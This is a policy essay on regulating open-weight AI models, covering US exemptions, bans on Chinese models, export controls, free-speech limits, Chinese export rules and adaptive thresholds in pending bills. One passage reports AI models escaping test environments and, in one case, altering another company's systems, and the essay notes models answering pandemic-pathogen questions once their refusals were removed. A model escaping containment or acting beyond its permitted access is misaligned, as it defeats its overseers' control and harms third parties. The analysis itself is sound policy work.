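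There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Users may strip out a model's approved safeguards within minutes of its publication. Tests and delays also burden start-ups most, because they have the fewest resources to absorb them. And reviewing American open models could remove very little risk of misuse at present, because someone who wants a model without safeguards can already download the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better than the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo.

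Removable safeguards are a weak argument against testing a model. They are a reason to test an altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone but not that the answer was right. A review would need to find that out. MacCarthy's own reply to the argument is that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is less convincing, because the developer of a closed model can shut off a customer's fine-tuned version, and distillation produces a new model instead of altering the old one.

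Some risks don't depend on a hostile user. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Researchers also reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, doing so would free the newer model from a review that applies to closed models of similar ability. A developer in a hurry could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, even though publication can't be undone.

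The exemption therefore does little harm while American open models trail Chinese ones, but it could do a lot of harm as soon as an American one leads. Exempting weak models, whether open or closed, would spare most start-ups without creating this gap.

### Barring American companies from Chinese models

MacCarthy argues that a review has no force unless the government can ban a model that fails it. The closest the US government came to banning open-weight models was a set of proposals in the summer of 2026 aimed at Chinese developers. According to Lawfare, the main proposals were to add Moonshot AI to the Entity List (foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements), to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and to impose sanctions. The administration adopted no general ban. Instead, on 8 September, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of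 "industrial-scale" distillation in an advisory that recommended defences to American developers, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

Distillation, if it happened on that scale, harmed the American companies whose models were copied. It is not evidence that Chinese models help criminals more than other open models do, so it can't by itself justify a ban meant to prevent misuse.

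A ban on Chinese models would bind American businesses, universities and cloud companies. Many start-ups use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and would have to switch to weaker or more expensive ones. Security companies that use them to find flaws would lose a tool that attackers could still use. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that "bad actors abroad would simply download them", and an American criminal could do the same.

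MacCarthy replies that the law still bans guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, even though some people break those laws. Guns are a poor comparison, because deleting a file may leave a thousand copies, while confiscating a gun removes it. His better argument is that US law can reach sites like Hugging Face, where most people get model weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers many people rent to run them. A ban would push the models to the parts of the internet where stolen credit cards are traded, which would deter people who don't know how to find them there. Since AI seems to help novices most with the first steps of an attack, making models harder to get might stop some of them.

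A hosting ban would do much less against experienced criminals. In the earlier invented example of 600 successful attacks with open-weight models, suppose that 90 ran on machines rented from American companies. If the ban stopped 30 of these, and the other attackers moved to a foreign host, their own machines or an older model, it would prevent 5% of the 600 attacks, while every law-abiding user would lose access. The ban would prevent a larger share if the model were so large that few people could run it outside a commercial data centre.

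A ban can also protect the organizations that obey it. If a model had a hidden fault that made it write insecure code, a hospital that never used it would be safer. This risk may justify keeping a particular model out of government offices or power stations after testing it. But a hidden fault is a different risk from misuse, and a government that restricts a model because of one should not count protection from the other as a benefit without evidence.

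### Where export controls can still act

Export controls are nearly useless on published model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a US rule of January 2025 did not cover them. Just Security explains that applying controls to them would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam concludes that controls can still work at the right "chokepoints", where a few companies supply something that many people need.

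| Where the control applies | Whom it can affect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Foreign developers training future models | Published models, and training methods that need fewer chips |
| Remote computing | Foreign developers who rent those chips in other countries | Developers with enough chips of their own, and customers who hide who they are |
| Websites that host weights | Casual users looking for a model | Copies that people pass to one another |
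| Cloud companies | Attackers who rent machines to run a large model | Small models on private computers, and foreign cloud companies |

Chip controls have the longest record. FDD (2025), an American think tank that supports them, argues that they raise China's costs, stretch its timelines and give the United States time to deploy its own AI first. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive open-weight model by using memory better and training on synthetic data. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. These accounts are compatible, since a control can slow a developer down without stopping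 it. Judging open-weight risk therefore requires estimating how long the delay lasts.

A new rule may provide some evidence. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, might slip from November to 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases might grow from six months to twelve or more. These are forecasts, made when the rule was nine days old.

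If they are right, the gain is modest. Suppose each Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed models when it comes out, and closed models improve steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten, so defenders would gain three months on average. They would gain less if DeepSeek or Alibaba released a better model in between. The lag would grow by more if each new Moonshot model started further behind.

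Chip controls may also encourage open releases. Webster notes that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their users while training the next model, which gives them more reason to publish their weights. If controls both slowed the development of Chinese models and kept more of them open, the net effect on misuse would be hard to predict.

Other analysts would shift attention to the companies that provide access to models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* recommends looking to cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that these companies are often best placed to prevent misuse, and would drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Unlike chip controls, this approach can reach an attacker who is using a published model today, but only if the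 attacker rents a machine from a company that cooperates. A cloud company can also see less than the developer of a closed model, because the customer runs the software and may encrypt the traffic. It could still check who rents enough machines to run a model the size of Kimi K3.

### Whether weights are speech

US courts might strike down a rule against publishing model weights. The First Amendment protects free speech, and judges are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. But Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

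The closest precedents concern encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no person wrote them, and nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers do publish weights for others to study, and studying them reveals things that a written description would not. Even if courts decided that weights were speech, the government could still restrict them if it had a strong enough reason and showed that the danger was real and the rule no broader than necessary.

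Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting to learn whether they are required. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed time and allow a prompt court ruling. If the same requirements applied to model weights, officials might have only weeks to make their case, so they would need most of their tests ready before a developer applied. A rule that made developers prove their models safe would also be hard to defend in court, because it puts the burden of proof on the publisher.

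This objection is weaker against controls on chips and rented computing, because they apply to goods and services. It is also weaker against voluntary testing agreements with developers, as long as the government doesn't punish those who decline.

### What China supports and what it controls

Webster observes that Chinese officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. The releases also benefited China by putting its technology into use around the world and competing with expensive American services, and they may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. But Chinese support for openness has never been unconditional. When President Xi Jinping called for open source in July, he put equal stress on security, and Chinese rules for generative AI already require the state to give development and security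 equal emphasis.

The export controls that two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 follow the same pattern. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster for the three tests for large models: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion weights, or capabilities among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

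The exemptions are generous. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, more or less as soon as a company files, and exempts technology that is already public. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and APIs, which the ministry does not count as exporting the technology. The US government took the opposite view of hosted access when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence in June.

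Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, while the ministries work on the final list. Within a week, the state-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish their models and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the interim system did not stop the release of the most capable open-weight model in the world. But officials now have a way to learn of a release in advance, and they could stop granting licences automatically next year. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so.

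Hacking is the most likely reason for a change. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because they already watch the Chinese internet closely, but thinks that attacks on Chinese interests could prompt a change. In its answers, the ministry also worries that criminals or other non-state groups might use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. General models can do both, and if officials applied these two entries to a model like GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks, the automatic licence might not be enough to allow its export.

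Tougher options have been under discussion for months. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recalls reports from July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes a range of ideas from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China. Foreign governments can watch for several signs of a shift:

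- The final list drops the automatic licence for open-source releases or attaches conditions to it. Public comments closed on 15 November.
- A leading developer offers a new model through its API but misses the date it gave for publishing the weights.
- Officials refuse a registration, or start asking for test results before they accept one.
- Someone uses a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on Chinese systems.

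A missed date alone would be weak evidence, since a company may also hold back weights to earn more from its own service.

### How far one country can lower the risk alone

A government that restricts its own developers mostly delays the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead those developers are. Suppose an American company wanted to release an open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Chinese open-weight models have recently taken four to five months to reach that level. If the American release would add 60 successful attacks a month until a Chinese model caught up, blocking it would prevent 240 to 300 attacks. After that, the block would prevent hardly any, unless defenders had used the delay to fix weaknesses in their systems.

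China could currently achieve more by acting alone. If it stopped releasing open-weight models, the best new ones would be American, and the gap between open and closed models on a general index would widen from three months to about six. The gap could grow further if American developers slowed down without Chinese models to learn from.

Several conditions would make acting alone more effective. If a model needs millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, attackers depend on data centres, many within reach of US law. This advantage shrinks as people make smaller versions of the model. A restriction also gains more time if few other developers could build the same model. And a government can adopt defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, regardless of what its rivals do.

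The largest change would come from an agreement between the US and China. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market, and using that as leverage. The leverage is limited because a company that gives its weights away can reach American users without selling them anything, but it would matter to Chinese companies that want to sell hosted services there. The two governments already have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which they set up in September 2026. A sensible place to start would be biological weapons, where Amodei thought a limited agreement was possible. If both governments acted on the same test, neither could argue that the other would allow a dangerous release anyway.

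## Rules built to be revised: indicators, thresholds and review dates

A restriction that delays a capability by four or five months is most useful to a government that already knows how it will use the time. An adaptive policy sets out that plan in advance by stating what officials will watch, when they will review the rule and which results would lead them to change it. NTIA proposed such a policy in 2024, and several laws and bills now contain parts of one.

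### NTIA's cycle

NTIA recommended that officials collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and act if the evidence crosses them. For each risk, officials would keep at least one indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. Indicators can be technical, such as a model's ability to operate other software, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily people can buy the materials for a weapon. The risks covered should include unlikely ones, and officials should also track benefits wherever a decision depends on weighing them against risks.

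Crossing a threshold would not automatically lead to a restriction. NTIA wanted the government to consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and to ask first whether it could address the risk better without restricting the weights, for example by improving filters for fraudulent email or limiting physical materials. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, which is why much of its advice concerns hiring technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers.

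Some risks have no good indicator yet. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to keep tracking important risks even if nobody can measure them. Governments need to do the same. Otherwise their lists will mostly cover risks that are easy to test, such as hacking, and leave out harder ones, such as laboratory work in biology.

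### The template, filled in for hospitals

The appendix to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) works through one example, in which AI models enable more people to build a weapon. One indicator is how much education a person needs to build it with a model's help, from a doctorate to none. The other is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each indicator has four levels, and each cell in the resulting 16-cell grid lists the responses to consider: do nothing, restrict models, restrict materials, or put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models.

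If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the grid suggests restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build it but the materials were already heavily regulated, the only option listed is to restrict models, presumably because little more could be done about the materials. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists in each risk.

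Hackers need no special materials, so a grid for hacking needs different indicators. Suppose a government fears that people with little training will use an open-weight model to break into hospitals. It could track which models can complete an attack on a simulated hospital network, and how long hospitals take to install urgent repairs. With invented thresholds, the prepared responses might be:

- 0: keep testing
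- 1: pay for faster repairs at hospitals
- 2: give hospitals' security teams early access to the closed model
- 3: require a period of hosted access before anyone publishes the weights of a model that can complete the attack
- 4: have cloud companies check customers who rent enough machines to run such a model

| Time hospitals take to install an urgent repair | No model can complete the attack | Only closed models can | An open-weight model can |
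|---|---|---|---|
| Under a week | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A week to a month | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Over a month | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |

NTIA's grid does not distinguish between closed and open models, but the difference is essential to this decision. The middle column covers the period for making policy, when the government can still influence whether the capability becomes public. The right-hand column omits response 3 because the weights are already out, and response 2 because hospitals can download a capable model themselves.

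In the British tests of December 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first simulated network in three of ten attempts, so hospitals with similar networks would belong in the right-hand column. Neither that model nor Mythos 5 completed the attack on the hardest network, so hospitals that are as well defended would still belong in the left-hand column.

However, ten attempts are too few to justify an expensive response. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 30%. A model with a true rate of 15% would succeed in at least three of ten attempts about 18% of the time, causing a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 50% would fall below the threshold, and so be missed, about 5% of the time. With 40 attempts and the same 30% threshold (12 successes), the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1% and the chance of a miss to less than 1%. The 30 extra attempts would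 cost roughly $1,400, at the $46 or so that UK AISI paid for a long run with GLM-5.2.

### Planning by pathways

The template shows which responses suit the present situation, but not what to do when one stops working. For that, NTIA cited dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from water management. Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat set it out in 2013 and applied it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where planners must plan water management decades ahead without knowing how the climate or the economy will change.

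The planners first set their goals and list the available actions. For each action, they work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet the goals, called its adaptation tipping point. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea rises by half a metre. The planners can calculate that level fairly well, but the sea might reach it in 2050 or in 2090. They then draw a map, similar to an underground railway map, that shows which actions remain available after each tipping point. Finally, they choose a first action and decide what to monitor and which readings should trigger the next action.

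A pathway for the hospital example might look like this.

| Action | Tipping point | What officials would watch | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give defenders early access to the best closed model | Open-weight models catch up before defenders finish their repairs | Capability lag and repair times | Require hosted access first |
| Require hosted access before publication | A developer outside the rule publishes an equally capable model | Releases and announcements abroad | Have cloud companies check customers |
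| Have cloud companies check customers | Attackers can run such models on their own machines | The cost of the hardware needed | Replace or disconnect systems that hospitals can't repair |

Officials have to start the next action before they reach the tipping point. If open models trail closed ones by *L* months, and officials need *m* months to measure a new capability, *d* to decide and *i* to put the response in place, they will be ready in time only if

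*m* + *d* + *i* ≤ *L*

If open models trail closed ones by four months, and testing and deciding take a month each, officials have two months left to respond. If the response takes six months, they have to act on an earlier sign, such as a closed model completing an easier version of the attack.

The comparison with water management has limits. Engineers who build a low dyke can usually raise it later, but a government that permits an open release can't switch to another path later. The map should therefore show which options each release would close off. The sea also rises slowly, whereas the hacking ability of closed models jumped in the spring of 2026. A government that tested once a year could miss both the early sign and the tipping point, so it should test every major closed model as it comes out.

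### How fixed numbers go out of date

The size limit in the 2023 executive order was out of date within about six months, when Meta's Llama 3 8B fell below it yet beat the larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Much of the explanation lies in the training. The computing used to train a language model is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens of training text. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion:

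- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The smaller model was trained with almost as much computing power as the larger one, and with newer methods and data, but a limit based on size accounted for none of this.

Other rules set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. These numbers also go out of date, and can become too loose and too strict at the same time. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a rule set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will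 exceed the threshold with models that are unremarkable by then.

NTIA treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough first step for choosing which models to examine. Its longer list of factors includes the training data, the types of information a model can handle, how many people use it and how well it does on particular tasks. Developers can estimate training computing before a model exists, so it is useful for deciding which models to test. Decisions about those models should then be based on the test results.

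### Ways to keep a rule current

A threshold can rise automatically if it depends on what people can already download. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release would have raised the threshold. This avoided restricting exports of models weaker than those foreigners could already get for free. The approach was never tested, because the department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

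A government could use the same idea to review only those open releases that are more capable than the best existing open-weight model. Officials would not need to keep updating a numerical threshold. But the threshold would rise whenever a foreign developer released a better open-weight model, so the rule would also need a cap on total risk. China's draft export controls also use a relative test, covering models among the world's ten most capable regardless of how dangerous they are.

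The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that the Act's safety and reporting duties apply to these models. The European Commission can amend the threshold as methods and hardware improve, through a form of secondary law called a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. That wait alone could use up most of a capability lag of four to seven months. The Commission can act faster by designating a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

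The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from supplying some of the technical documentation that others must provide, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a very capable open model has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, just as the developer of a closed one does. Europe thus avoids the gap in the US framework of August 2026, under which a developer can escape review by publishing the weights.

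Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but these periods are long. In three years, open models could catch up with the closed models of the day five to nine times.

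Exemptions for open weights are better suited to short expiry dates than restrictions are. If legislators do nothing and a restriction expires, developers may publish models that nobody can recall, whereas if an exemption expires, they have to wait. California's SB 53 has a review date but no expiry date. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though legislators can ignore the advice.

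A rule can require new tests when a model changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to retest after a material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's design, its tools and abilities as an agent, or how it is released. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the main checks before each decision to continue with a major stage of development or release.

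With an open-weight model, other people make many of these changes after publication. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that alters a model counts as its new provider if the alteration used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Aipolis would similarly exempt altered versions that stay below a computing limit. But people can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing, so rules like these exclude the alterations that matter most for misuse. Changes outside the model can matter as much. The attack framework ARTEX, for example, made existing models more useful to attackers without changing their weights. Governments should therefore run their own new tests of the best published models, perhaps every six months and whenever an important new tool comes out.

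### Eighteen months against four to seven

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
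| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. When its sponsors published an outline in November, one of them, Representative Sara Jacobs, described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The exception is the power to halt a model by emergency order, which would start almost immediately.

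In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and most of it took effect on 1 July 2028. By then, the best open-weight models would match closed models released between December 2027 and March 2028. Any hacking task that closed models could do when the bill became law would have been possible with open-weight models for 11 to 14 months.

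A new regulator needs time to hire people and write rules, but it may not need 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for three sets of rules, including the criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially modified a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The 180 days is about as long as the lag.

Legislators can write bills quickly too, but passing them takes much longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the core of the June draft became a formal bill in seven weeks. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress can't repeat this process every time a capability spreads, so a law should set the procedure and let the regulator update the numbers.

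The executive branch moves faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a later president can cancel such measures just as quickly, as happened to the executive order that commissioned the NTIA report.

### How the bills treat open weights

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills and mention no separate treatment of open models in any of them. Under the SAFE draft, the government would test models before developers deploy them inside or outside the company. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Publishing weights is a release in the ordinary sense, so both bills would probably cover it, though a developer might argue that posting a file is not deployment. The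 2025 Senate bill avoids this dispute because its definition of "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system.

The FRONTIER Act's coverage depends more on the kind of company. Its July version covers large developers, identified by their revenue, spending and the computing power they use for training. They would have to publish and follow a safety plan. The June draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue is a poor guide to the risk from open weights, because a company may earn little from a model it gives away.

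Some of the proposed powers would also work differently on open models. An emergency order can stop an open release only if officials issue it before publication, so they need to know the release is coming. Congress could require 30 days' notice before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and could make that requirement take effect with the emergency power, long before the rest of the law.

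The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. The final text should make clear whether this includes actions by a copy that somebody else has altered. If it does, few companies will want to publish weights, but if it doesn't, even a slight alteration might leave victims with nobody to sue.

### Who sets the thresholds

Companies know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from thresholds that suit them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward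 AI safety law* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

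Figures such as 50 people and $1 billion specify how much damage counts, but not how likely it must be. The regulator has to estimate that probability before a release, and a law that requires only "a risk" could cover a 50% chance or one in a million. It also matters whether the damage has to come from one event. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model in 1,000 attacks on clinics, each costing $2 million. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that state laws require the harm to arise from a single incident, while the June draft did not. The June draft's wording suits open models better, because much of their harm comes from many small cases.

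The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives useful advice even though Z.ai, one of its authors, has a stake in the rules. It recommends reserving the strictest scrutiny for open models that lead closed ones, which benefits Z.ai because its own models trail closed ones. But it also recommends lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards. This second recommendation is more persuasive because it goes against Z.ai's interest.

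A government can reduce the influence of interested parties by having a body with no stake in the results set the thresholds and by publishing them before the tests. Anyone who wants to change a threshold after seeing a result should have to explain publicly why the original threshold was wrong.

### Thresholds that nobody acts on

Monitoring can also replace action. Under NTIA's proposal, officials need only consider a response when a threshold is crossed. They could commission another study, or decide that the threshold was too low, while open models catch up.

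The remedy is to make the response start by default. When a model crosses a threshold, the prepared measure would begin after 30 days unless a named official published reasons for stopping it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* links results to decisions in a similar way. A developer publishes a model in the green zone, restricts or stages its release in the yellow zone, and suspends its release in the red zone. However, developers classify their own models and could be tempted to put a valuable one in a lower-risk zone.

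Automatic responses will sometimes follow false alarms, so they should do little harm or be easy to reverse. Money for hospital repairs is useful even if the alarm was false. A short delay to a release loses some benefits, but a permanent restriction does much more damage if it is wrong, so it should require a deliberate decision.

### Rules that developers can plan for

A company may spend many months and a lot of money on a model it intends to publish, then find that the threshold has changed. Permanent thresholds would avoid this, but they would soon stop fitting the models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. He would rely on a competitive market of independent verifiers. Developers would then choose their own verifiers, so the government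 would have to ensure that lenient ones didn't win the most business.

Developers can plan more easily if the procedure stays the same and the thresholds change on known dates. A regulator could publish new thresholds every six months, in March and September, to roughly match the capability lag. The thresholds in force when a developer submitted a model for testing would continue to apply to that model, unless new evidence showed a severe danger. Developers can also offer a model as a service first, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that they earn money from it even if they have to withhold the weights.

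The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases its thresholds partly on a society's resilience, so they can loosen as defences improve. In the hospital grid, cutting repair times from over a month to under a week removes the need for hosted access before publication. So a developer that wants to publish would have a reason to help hospitals with their repairs.

### Tightening before publication

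When a government loosens a rule, developers can publish the models they had been holding back, but tightening it affects only models that are not yet public. A good rule therefore has to allow for quick tightening. The July version of the FRONTIER Act authorised the regulator to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which would release developers from the law, but gave it no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, the regulator would probably have to go back to Congress. Aipolis would let the regulator adjust computing thresholds in both directions, which is safer.

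Regulators could abuse the power to tighten rules quickly, so these changes should be temporary. The rules might let a regulator lower a threshold immediately for 90 days, and renew the change only with new test results. Without that condition, repeated renewals could amount to a permanent ban. Loosening could go through normal public consultation, with a deadline so that officials don't postpone it indefinitely.

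Even the fastest regulator will sometimes be too late, because the model is foreign or because people discover what it can do only after its release. Each threshold therefore needs one response for unpublished models and another for published ones. If a published model turns out to help novices attack hospitals, officials could warn hospitals, pay for urgent repairs and have cloud companies check who rents machines to run it. They should agree beforehand on the budget and who will do what, since attackers can start using the model immediately.
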